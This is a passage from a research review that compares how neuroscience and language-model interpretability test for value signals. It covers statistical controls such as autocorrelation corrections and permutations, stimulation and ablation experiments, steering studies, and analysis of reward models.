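On the real recordings, three of the four tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth test, which swapped sessions, found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Signals for the value of the chosen option passed every test in every area.

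Shin and colleagues argue that swapping sessions is too strict a test for an experiment like theirs. Every session used the same four pairs of reward probabilities, the better side switched at the start of each block, and the blocks were similar in length. The value of going left in one session therefore resembled either its value in another session or the mirror image of that value. A neuron that really represents value will also correlate with values from the wrong sessions, which raises the threshold it has to pass. This is a good objection, and it may also apply to the recordings that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed, depending on how similar those sessions were.

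The reply's weak point is that deviations in its artificial neurons' firing rates fade quickly. Each neuron kept 80% of any deviation from one trial to the next, so only about a tenth was left after ten trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had argued that the correlations that matter extend over tens of trials, and that nobody can estimate them well from a session of a few hundred trials. Neurons that drift over a whole session might therefore pass the new tests more than 5% of the time.

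The two groups disagree less about policy than their papers' titles suggest. Shin and colleagues used the difference between the action values as a stand-in for policy, and the sum for how good the situation is overall. Among the rats' action-value neurons, 26% to 63% also correlated with the sum, depending on the area, and 13% to 43% with the difference. At most 23% in any area correlated only with an action value. Drift probably doesn't explain away the value signals in the striatum, but most of the neurons that carry them also carry other decision variables.

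### Neighbouring tokens

Drift is also a problem in language models, because a network's activations change gradually over the course of a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how the similarity between a network's activations at two positions in a text depends on the distance between them. In five open models, the similarity generally lasted over longer distances in deeper layers. Some of the similarity never faded, because each text has an average activation that all its tokens share. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations for the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the activations for the current token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, and found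 that some of the extracted features kept firing in later, unrelated parts.

The values researchers want to find often change gradually too. Xu and colleagues look for neurons that track a model's chance of solving a problem, and this chance may barely change for many tokens at a time.

A formula that the statistician Maurice Bartlett published in 1935 shows how much this matters. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give it as

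effective samples = N × (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ)

where N is the number of measurements and ρₓ and ρᵧ are the autocorrelations of the two signals, meaning the correlation of each signal with itself one step earlier. Suppose a researcher records a unit over 1,000 tokens and compares it with an estimate of value at each token, and both have an autocorrelation of 0.95. The product is 0.9025, so the effective number of samples is

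1,000 × 0.0975 / 1.9025 ≈ 51

If the unit and the value correlate at 0.1, a test that assumes 1,000 independent tokens gives a p-value of about 0.002, which looks like strong evidence, but with 51 effective samples the p-value is about 0.5. The correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 independent tokens. If either signal had no autocorrelation, the product of the two autocorrelations would be zero and all 1,000 tokens would count as independent samples.

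Errors of this size occur in practice. Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, scanned at another time. About 35% of the correlations were significant under a test that ignored autocorrelation. Their own correction, which is more general than Bartlett's, reduced this to 2.6%.

For text, 51 is probably too high. Bartlett's formula assumes that the similarity between tokens shrinks by the same factor with every step, but part of the similarity that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured never shrinks. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a more flexible version, which estimates the autocorrelation at every distance and uses the resulting effective sample size in an ordinary t-test. This version still requires the pattern of correlation to stay the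 same throughout the text, but Lubana and colleagues found that it changes with position. In the extreme case, the value is a single score for each response, so 1,000 tokens from ten responses provide only ten independent samples.

A safer method is to permute whole responses. The researcher pairs the activations from each response with the values from a different one, recalculates the correlation and repeats this many times. The observed correlation has to exceed nearly all of the permuted ones. Each response keeps its slow changes, so the permuted data can produce the same accidental correlations as the real data. Shuffling single tokens would destroy those changes and make almost any observed correlation look significant.

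Shin and colleagues' objection also applies to this test. If the chance of success rises steadily through most solutions, a unit that does represent value will also correlate with values from other solutions. Subtracting the average value at each position first would reduce the problem, as would choosing solutions in which the chance of success rises and falls at different points. Several answers to one prompt aren't independent, so if the claim is about differences between prompts, the answers to each prompt should be kept together when shuffling.

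Training a probe requires a similar precaution, which is to split the data by response rather than by token. Splitting by token puts nearly identical readings from neighbouring tokens in both the training and test sets, so the probe can do well by recognising the response. Gilg and colleagues' main experiment didn't have this problem because they took one reading per task.

### Finished answers and true statements

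Language models also have counterparts of the policy neuron, which correlates with value because it tracks something related. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) describe one from their own results in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They were looking for the features of good reasoning inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning run, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. This is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning.

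From 16,384 features, the researchers selected some that separated the two groups very well. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.79 for the selected features and 0.005 for all the features together. The higher score is partly a result of selecting features that separated the groups.

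They also found that the groups differed in length and format. The high-reward solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the low-reward ones, and 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the solutions, not the network's activations, ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one 83% of the time in cross-validation and 75% of the time on held-out data. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer ranked them correctly 70% of the time.

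Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the model finished its solution. But the 70% figure is uncertain (plus or minus 20 points), and the word-based classifier did just as well after they removed digits and answer formatting. So the groups also differed in other vocabulary, perhaps because they contained different kinds of problem. Either way, much of the difference is visible in the text, and the features provide little evidence of a representation of good reasoning.

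In another control, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on ordinary text. Its features didn't separate the groups at all, even when they picked the 50 that differed most. They attribute the original 0.79 to fitting and testing on the same solutions. To rule out an effect of selecting by reward, they would have to train an autoencoder on similar solutions without that selection, which they leave for later work.

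Completeness is a difficult confound for reward because a solution must reach an answer to be marked correct. Truth is similarly related to preference, since people generally approve of true statements, and the two overlap inside language models.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which its activations varied most just before it answered, and a statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's choice at 0.89. They found a second direction in the same way while the model judged whether words were positive or negative, and a third while it judged whether statements about alphabetical order were right or wrong. When they measured the same items along different directions,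 positions along the first correlated at 0.96 with positions along the second and at 0.995 with positions along the third.

The directions themselves are less alike than these figures suggest. They correlated at only 0.56 and 0.64, or angles of roughly 56 and 50 degrees. Both sets of figures can be right. If true and false statements differ mainly along one line in activation space, any direction that isn't at right angles to that line will put them in nearly the same order. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would correlate at close to zero, so what the model treats as good and what it treats as true overlap heavily, but they aren't one representation. In the eight models Lu and colleagues tested, the correlations between directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for positive words and from 0.38 to 0.80 for alphabetical order.

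The axis these models share across tasks may represent agreement more than truth. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the alphabetical statements right. Its activations along the axis perfectly separated the statements it called right from those it called wrong, but separated true statements from false ones much less well. Lu and colleagues therefore use the term "assent". They took every measurement just before the model gave a favourable or unfavourable answer, so part of the overlap between tasks could be preparation to say yes. A probe for preferences could pick up the same thing, which may explain why Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true statements from false ones.

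### Five controls and what they exclude

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis of the time ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks should be checked the same way, by running the full analysis on something known to lack the mechanism in question. If B such runs produce k results at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 runs and 0.0099 with 100.

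The controls below start with the most general explanations and move to more specific ones.

1. Random labels exclude overfitting and lucky selection. The researcher shuffles the values, moving whole responses together, and repeats every step, including the choice of the best layer or unit. Repeating only the last step would miss the kind of selection that produced Nagilla and colleagues' 0.79. The control also catches leaks between training and test data, because a probe that predicts meaningless labels on the test set must be recognising responses it has already seen.

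2. Untrained networks exclude information that was in the input from the start. A network with random weights still mixes the words it receives, and a probe can often recover them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes for whether film reviews were positive, trained on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A result like this doesn't mean that the trained network lacks the information, only that the probe gives no evidence that training put it there.

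3. Text-only baselines exclude whatever a simpler reader could get from the wording. Counting words was enough to expose the problem in Nagilla and colleagues' data. A trained text encoder, like the one Gilg and colleagues used, is a harder baseline to beat because it also captures meaning. The untrained network can't replace this control, since a trained network might have learned to represent the subject of a text without representing its value.

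4. Held-out topics, which Gilg and colleagues also used, exclude probes that learn which subjects have high values. Cues that work the same way in every topic survive this control. A probe that detected boxed answers, for instance, would carry over from algebra to geometry without any trouble.

5. Designs that decorrelate value from its companions exclude the particular rivals they target. To separate correctness from completeness, a researcher could collect equal numbers of finished solutions that are right, finished solutions that are wrong, unfinished ones that the model usually goes on to solve and unfinished ones that it usually fails. A value signal should distinguish good from bad among both the finished and the unfinished solutions. To separate preference from truth, the statements could be welcome and true, welcome and false, unwelcome and true, or unwelcome and false. Like the coloured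 cues proposed for the striatum, these designs require the researcher to think of the rival beforehand, and they offer no protection against one that nobody has considered.

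## Testing whether the signal drives choice

A signal can pass all of these controls and still have no effect on what the system does. Suppose a network's choice depends on unit 1, and unit 2 copies unit 1. A probe could predict the choice equally well from either unit. To find out which one the choice depends on, we would have to change each unit separately and see whether the choice changes.

Researchers can add to a signal, through electrical stimulation or steering, or remove it, through inactivation or ablation, and the two tests can give different answers. Imagine a company where either of two managers can approve expenses. Forging one manager's signature, which is like adding a signal, gets a claim paid, so the signature is sufficient. Sending that manager on holiday is like removing the signal. Claims still get paid because the other manager signs them, so the first manager's signature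 isn't necessary. An auditor who looked only at the holiday would wrongly conclude that the first manager had nothing to do with expenses. Testing only with forgery could lead the auditor to credit a manager with approving expenses when they never sign anything, since the accounts office might honour their signature anyway.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys

In experiments published in 2020, Ballesta and colleagues passed current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two juices. The current excited the offer value cells for both juices, so it wasn't obvious which juice should benefit. They predicted the answer from the way these cells adapt, which is by spreading their firing rates over the range of values offered in a session. Suppose juice A's portions are worth between 0 and 10, juice B's are worth between 0 and 5, and the cells for each juice fire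 between 0 and 20 times per second. Two extra spikes per second then add 1 to the apparent value of A but only 0.5 to that of B, so the monkey should shift towards A.

At 50 microamps, choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, though the correlation across 96 sessions was modest, at about 0.34. The shift was no smaller in sessions where the monkey had split its choices evenly, which is evidence against the idea that a disturbed monkey was just falling back on the juice it usually chose, often the one with the wider range. When the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges, choices tended to shift towards whichever juice had the wider range. The shift disappeared at 100 microamps or more. Strong currents can send impulses backwards along nerve fibres, where they collide with natural ones, so the stimulation no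 longer amounts to raising a value.

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers tested whether the region also compares the values. They presented the two offers one after the other, so the comparison could begin only with the second. They used much weaker currents (5 to 15 microamps). Current during the second offer made choices noisier without changing how much of one juice the monkeys would trade for the other. Current during the first offer didn't make choices noisier, although it should have if it had blurred the values themselves. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded as fast, and were no more likely to repeat their last choice.

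This evidence is weaker than the 2020 evidence. Choices became noisier at 5 to 15 microamps and at 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mostly excite inhibitory cells and so upset a balance that moderate currents preserve. Current during the second offer could also have degraded the monkey's memory of the first, which would make choices noisier without affecting the comparison.

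### Inactivating it in rats and mice

WashU Medicine, the medical school where the team worked, described the values in the 2020 study as "a necessary part of making a choice". Stimulation can't show that the values are necessary. That requires removal experiments, and their results conflict.

Gardner and colleagues trained six rats to choose between different numbers of pellets in two flavours. They used a virus to make cells in the medial orbitofrontal cortex fire less under green light. The light came on in half the trials, and on some days the researchers blocked the cable so that no light reached the brain. With or without the light, the rats valued one pellet of the preferred flavour at about 1.65 of the other on average, and the experiment could have detected a change of roughly a tenth. The light also didn't make their choices noisier or less consistent across flavours. Consistency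 here means that if a rat values one banana pellet at two grain pellets, and one grain pellet at one and a half bacon pellets, it should value one banana pellet at about three bacon pellets.

The researchers also checked that the inactivation worked. In slices of the rats' brains, light suppressed the cells' firing. In a task where each pellet required more lever presses than the last, rats gave up sooner when the light was on, although they ate just as much free food. The same laboratory had already inactivated the lateral part of the region, which also left choices unchanged, even though it abolished the rats' usual response to a food losing its value.

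Gardner and colleagues conclude that several circuits can each support a familiar choice. Their rats were well practised, and the orbitofrontal cortex may matter more when options are new or changing. Neither experiment inactivated both parts at once, so one may also have compensated for the other.

In mice, by contrast, Kuwabara and colleagues concluded that the lateral orbital area is closely involved in the decision, and Ballesta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report that inactivating it made the mice's choices more erratic. The mice fell back on habits, such as repeating the last choice or always licking on one side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that lesions and inactivations of the region have produced conflicting results, and that manipulating other areas with value signals, such as the striatum and the thalamus,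 also affects decisions.

The monkey and rat results are compatible. Extra activity in one circuit can bias a choice while other circuits are working normally, and those other circuits can be enough to make the choice when the first is silenced. But the animals, tasks and amounts of practice differed, so confirming this explanation would require both tests in the same animals.

### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

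A signal can also affect learning without affecting the next choice. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, gave mice a task much like the one Daw and colleagues gave people. A mouse chose left or right, and each choice led to its usual port, upper or lower, 80% of the time and to the other port 20% of the time. For stretches of trials, one port gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds changed. Because one port's odds rose when the other's fell, a reward at the upper port was also evidence that the lower port was currently unlikely to give one.

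The mice's dopamine signals reflected this inference. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response to arriving at the lower port on the next trial was smaller, even though nothing had happened at the lower port in the meantime. When a port was more valuable, activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher on arrival and lower when the outcome came, as expected of a prediction error.

On the standard account, the prediction error at the outcome updates the values, and the updated values change the next choice. To test this, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in seven mice at the outcome on a quarter of trials. If dopamine were responsible for the effect of a reward, stimulation should have acted like a reward. It had no detectable effect on the next choice, and the data were about 21 times as likely if stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons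 in another seven mice had no detectable effect either.

The manipulations did affect behavior. The same stimulation, delivered just after a mouse chose left or right, made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation at the outcome made the mice start the next trial sooner. In a simpler task, inhibition made mice less likely to repeat what they had just done.

A mouse may use a reward as information about which port is good at the moment, and so change its choice without first having to learn new values for the ports. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a network that behaves this way. One part learned to predict what would happen next, and so came to track which port was good. Another part used prediction errors to learn what to do in each situation. After the network was trained and its weights were frozen, a reward still changed its next choice by changing the activity in the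 predicting part.

They then simulated a burst of dopamine at the outcome by updating the weights as a positive error would. This strengthened the last action, such as poking the upper port when it was lit, but didn't affect the choice between left and right at the start of the next trial. The simulation shows that dopamine could have taught the mice the task over many sessions without affecting their next choice. It doesn't show that mouse brains are organised this way.

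### "Value neurons" in language models

Xu and colleagues report a dramatic effect from removing "value neurons" from a language model. Each neuron is a single coordinate of the model's internal state. To find the value neurons, they trained a small two-layer network to predict from that state whether the model would answer a problem correctly. Training pushed the prediction after each token towards the prediction after the next token, and the last prediction towards the actual result, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the small network's weights on them. Discarding the lowest-ranked 99% hardly reduced the small network's accuracy, and the remaining 1% are the "value neurons".

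Before the model has written anything, these units predict success only moderately well. On average across four models and two sets of problems, the units ranked a problem the model went on to solve above one it went on to fail in 67% of pairs. Ranking by the model's stated confidence gave 52%, and ranking by question length alone gave 62%. The comparison favours the units, because the researchers used whichever share of units worked best. For the smallest model, question length did better than the units on both sets. The units may therefore partly reflect how difficult the question looks. At the end of a finished solution, the units' figure was mostly above 80%.

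For the "dopamine neurons", the researchers cut each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from each break to estimate its chance of success. They trained another small network to predict how much each paragraph changed that chance, using only changes larger than 0.3. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers. In the solutions that the paper illustrates, the best-known example, unit 1517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

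When the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted error, accuracy averaged 72% across three models, compared with 66% for random picks. This shows that researchers can use the information they read out of the network, but not that the network itself uses it.

To test whether the signal drives choice, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of "value neurons" in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%. The table gives the percentage accuracy after zeroing different units.

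| Layer | "Value neurons" | Random units | Units that predict the next token | Units with the largest weights | Units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

Wanda is a method that uses both weights and activations to decide which parts of a network matter. In layer 2, the researchers tried four more ways of choosing units that other work had found to be important or unusually active. None lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

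Zeroing the "value neurons" in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on a second set of mathematics problems from 93% to 53%, and on science questions from 82% to 66%. Factual recall changed little, rising by 3.6 points on one test and falling by 3 on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specific to reward. But zeroing damaged mathematics least in layer 2, and they don't report the same comparison for layer 5, where it destroyed almost all of the model's ability.

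General damage could also leave factual recall mostly intact, because factual answers are short. If the damage gave every token a 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a five-token answer would avoid such an error 98% of the time and a 300-token solution only 22%. A better comparison would be a long task that doesn't depend on estimating the chance of success, such as copying out a page of text.

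Since "value" here is only the chance of a correct answer, the units could also be tracking progress toward a solution. If the model uses this signal to choose its next step, raising it during a hopeless solution should make the model continue, and lowering it during a good one should make the model backtrack. Zeroing the units doesn't test either prediction. The researchers suggest steering them as a next step.

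Besides the overlap with units that have large activations, the researchers warn that the units might differ between small networks trained on different sets of solutions. The layer 2 controls partly address the overlap, but Wanda, which takes activations into account, also did serious damage in layer 3. The overlap could also explain why the units look stable. About 44% of the top 1% were the same in a base model and a version trained further, compared with 1% expected by chance, but units with large activations may also persist through that training. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results.

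### Hidden valence and later choices

Laboratory animals often come to prefer a room where they have received a pleasant drug, even when they are sober when they choose. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran a similar test on language models. To get a steering direction for valence (how good or bad a state is), they averaged a model's activations over short passages describing contentment, relief and other pleasant states, then subtracted the average for passages about states such as dread and frustration.

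A model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered it during the visits to one zone, turned the steering off, and asked which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to pick that zone. But it also made the descriptions more cheerful, so the model could have been responding to its own words.

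Their main experiment rules out this explanation by using the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the model has read and is used when it writes later tokens. The model first wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through it again, steering only at the tokens from visits to one zone, and turned steering off before asking it to choose. Because the text was identical across conditions, only the cache differed.

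In the open model OLMo-2-32B, stronger positive steering still raised the preference for the steered zone, and negative steering lowered it. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero, and directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, even though Gilg and colleagues' steering had swung its choices between tasks almost completely.

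Steering might have made the models more likely to name the zone regardless of the question. To check, Berg and Kaiser asked the models which zone they would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so the steering changed how the models ranked the zones.

The effect didn't depend on whose experience the text described. Steering the visits of a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's visits did, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The model also predicted that a third person, who had visited neither zone, would prefer the positively steered one. Steering seems to have given the zone a value in the economic sense that wasn't tied to any particular visitor.

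Comparing versions of OLMo from different stages of training suggests that a direction can exist without driving choice. The valence direction was nearly the same at every stage, but it had almost no effect on choices in the base model. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. However, the base model also hardly responded to the mood of the written descriptions, so it may just have been bad at answering the question.

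In a final experiment on OLMo, the steering stayed on unless the model used a tool to cancel it. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% for random directions. It gave itself positive steering in only 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when the researchers had imposed no steering, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are harder to interpret than the zone choices because the model could see the gloomy text it had written under steering.

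These results are evidence that the direction is sufficient to drive choice. The researchers themselves created the difference in value between meaningless labels. Nobody has shown that the same direction drives choices between options a model already has preferences about, or that removing it would change those choices. Berg and Kaiser say their results leave open whether the models experience anything.

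### A direction that separates well and steers badly

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the direction that best predicted a model's choice was not the best one for changing it. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a developer's instruction to answer in JSON (a data format) and a user's request for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer only 10% of the time. Before the model wrote anything, a probe on its activations could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how the instructions were phrased.

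This probe used the formula

direction = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the developer wins and when the user wins, and Σ measures how activations vary within each group. Dividing by the variation gives most weight to units that differ reliably, even if they differ only slightly.

An invented example shows why that can be bad for steering. Suppose unit A controls the outcome. Its averages differ by 4 between the groups, and its variance within each is 16. Unit B has no effect on the outcome, but its averages differ by 0.4 between the groups, and its variance within each is 0.04. If the two units vary independently, the formula gives A a weight of 4/16 = 0.25 and B a weight of 0.4/0.04 = 10. Steering a distance of 7 along this direction would move A by less than 0.2, while the groups' averages for A are 4 apart.

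On four of the conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama with several directions. Without steering, Llama followed the developer in 13.2% of intact answers. The best-separating direction raised this rate to only 15.6%. Averaging the directions from four ordinary probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53%. At a somewhat lower strength, the averaged direction reached 39.5%, while no single probe exceeded 26%. Averaging probably cancels what is specific to JSON or bulleted lists and keeps what the conflicts share.

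The steering results come from one model, and steering had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. The study is also about obedience rather than value. But with any probe, steering along its direction could fail even though the information drives behaviour through a different direction.

### How interventions mislead

Almost any large enough disturbance changes behaviour, and sometimes the change looks like the predicted effect. At one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' software counted 27.6% of answers as following the developer, which would have been double the normal rate, but 98.3% of the answers were endless repetition. They therefore scored only intact answers. Researchers can also check for general damage by changing random parts of the network by the same amount, and by testing an unrelated but equally demanding ability. Berg and Kaiser, for example, had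 models repeat an earlier description word for word. Most models could still do this under strong steering, though Gemma and one other model got noticeably worse.

Predicting the direction of the effect makes the test stronger still. Damage from steering might make a model avoid a zone, but it is unlikely to make the model prefer the zone under positive steering, reject it under negative steering, and reverse both answers when asked which zone to avoid.

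Interventions can also push a system into states it never enters by itself, and its behaviour in those states is weak evidence of how it normally works. The strong currents that abolished the monkeys' shift are an example, and setting a unit's activation to zero can cause the same problem. Suppose the activation normally runs from 40 to 60 and tracks value within that range. Setting it to either zero or its average of 50 removes the information about value, but zero moves it by at least 40 and the average by at most 10. If accuracy collapses only when the activation is set to zero, the loss of value information didn't cause the collapse.

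Activation patching uses activations from real runs, but the resulting combination may still be one that the network never produces by itself. For steering, the control is to measure how far ordinary text moves the activations along the chosen direction, then look for an effect within that range. Checking that the output is coherent is not enough, because a network may produce fluent text from a state it would never have reached without steering.

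Removing a signal can miss its real effect if a backup pathway takes over. Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's choices by adding their direction, but removing it changed almost nothing. Gardner and colleagues likewise found that inactivation left their rats' choices intact. They turned on the inactivating light in random trials, so the rats had no time to learn a new way of choosing, and any backup must already have been in place. A network with fixed weights can't relearn either, but its later layers may still compensate for the removal within the same run.

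The control is to remove the candidates together. In a network, a researcher can repeat Gilg and colleagues' cycle of removing a direction and training a new probe until no linear probe can recover the value. If choices still don't change, backup is a much less likely explanation. Each removal also damages the network more generally, so the researcher has to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

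## Looking inside a reward model

In one way, a reward model is easier to check than a brain or a policy. Its readout is r = w · h + b, so researchers already know that the direction w in the final state h produces the score. They don't know how the network computes h, or which properties of a text move h along w.

### Splitting a score by layer

The layers of such a network don't overwrite the state. Each layer reads the running state and adds to it in two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which works on one token at a time. With 32 layers there are 64 additions, so

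h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

where h₀ is the starting code for the last token. Multiplying everything by w gives

r = w · h₀ + w · a₁ + w · m₁ + … + w · a₃₂ + w · m₃₂ + b

Each term is a number of points, and the terms add up exactly to the score, whereas nobody can write a monkey's choice as a sum of this kind. A final step rescales h before the readout. Nadaf absorbs this rescaling into w, which works for any one text as long as the scaling factor stays fixed.

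However, a component's term in the sum can differ greatly from the effect of removing the component. For example, an invented network might have a state of two numbers, x and y, that both start at 0. The readout is r = y + 0.5, so it does not depend on x. On a correct answer, the score is 3.5.

| Layer | What it adds | Contribution to the score | Fall in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to x | 0 | 3 |
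| 2 | 1.5x to y | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 × (1.5x − y) to y | 0 | 0 |

Layer 2 directly contributes 3 of the 3.5 points. Without it, y is still 0 when layer 3 runs, so layer 3 adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the score falls only to 3.2. Layer 1 contributes nothing directly, but removing it lowers the score to 0.5 because the other two layers depend on the x it writes. Layer 3 appears to do nothing, whether measured by its direct contribution or by the effect of removing it alone. Only removing layers 2 and 3 together, which also lowers the score to 0.5, reveals that layer 3 is a backup for layer 2.

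### Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf compared the two measures in Skywork and ArmoRM, open reward models built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The comparison used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

The contributions came mostly from the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points.

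Activation patching produced a different list of components. Nadaf copied in activations from the rejected answer. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points and patching the second layer's changed it by 11.53, while patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. For a correctness pair, attention in the early-middle layers had the largest effects. Nadaf then ranked all 64 components by each measure and correlated the ranks.

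| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations are significant at the 5% level (both models on helpfulness, and Skywork on correctness), and all three are negative. But each comes from a single pair of answers, probably because patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, while computing the contributions takes ten seconds. Only Skywork's result on helpfulness remains significant after correction for the six tests.

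Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, saying that other paths make up for a missing late MLP, as in the invented network, but nothing downstream can replace the early layers. That may be right, but the early effects are suspiciously large. Patching in the rejected answer's activations should move the score towards the rejected answer's score. Across the helpfulness pairs, the two answers' scores differed by 6.4 points on average, yet the first-layer patch moved the score by nearly five times as much. The two answers have different words at each position, so a patch that early mixes the two texts, and some of the effect is probably general damage. The study therefore gives good reason not to use contributions as a substitute for interventions, but only weak evidence that the preference arises in the early layers.

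The ArmoRM figures are less informative than the Skywork ones. ArmoRM produces 19 scores for separate qualities and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single direction w. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions instead, so the contributions add up to a number that ArmoRM never outputs.

In another experiment, Nadaf added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to the running state at various strengths. Skywork's score changed in a straight line with the strength. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the network represents each concept as a direction, but any vector v added just before the readout at strength α changes the score by α(w · v), whatever v stands for. The results look a lot like this arithmetic, since the slope for all six concepts was 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between v and w. Confidence and hedging both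 raised the score although they are nearly opposites, so the six directions may share a component that none of their names describes.

### Probing for six qualities

The readout uses one direction of h, but the rest of h can hold information too. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MRMBench, a benchmark that uses a separate linear probe for each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe takes the reward model's final state and predicts how people labelled the answer for that quality. The easy version has two labels per quality and the hard version has three.

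On the easy version, probes on a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were right 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 75.2% for the Llama baseline. Harmlessness improved most, from 80.4% to 90.9%, and the other qualities improved by 2 to 5 points. Most of what the probes read was therefore already in the baseline. (Huo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they had trained the baseline on preferences, so it's hard to say what produced the gain.)

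The accuracies also need a comparison with guessing. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. A probe that gave every answer the more common label would get this score on every model if 90.9% of the test answers had that label. Huo and colleagues merged some of the original labels to balance the classes, but the identical scores suggest that this didn't work for complexity.

The main claim for MRMBench is that it predicts how good a policy will be after training. To test this, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two sizes of Llama and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. They used each reward model to train the same starting policy, then measured how often the trained policy beat the original. Win rates correlated with accuracy on MRMBench at 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and only 0.34 for RewardBench, two other benchmarks.

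With ten models, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.97, so MRMBench's lead over RM-Bench could be due to chance. The ten models differed only in size and amount of data, and more data probably improves both the probes and the policy. A developer choosing between reward models with different training recipes therefore can't assume that the correlation would hold.

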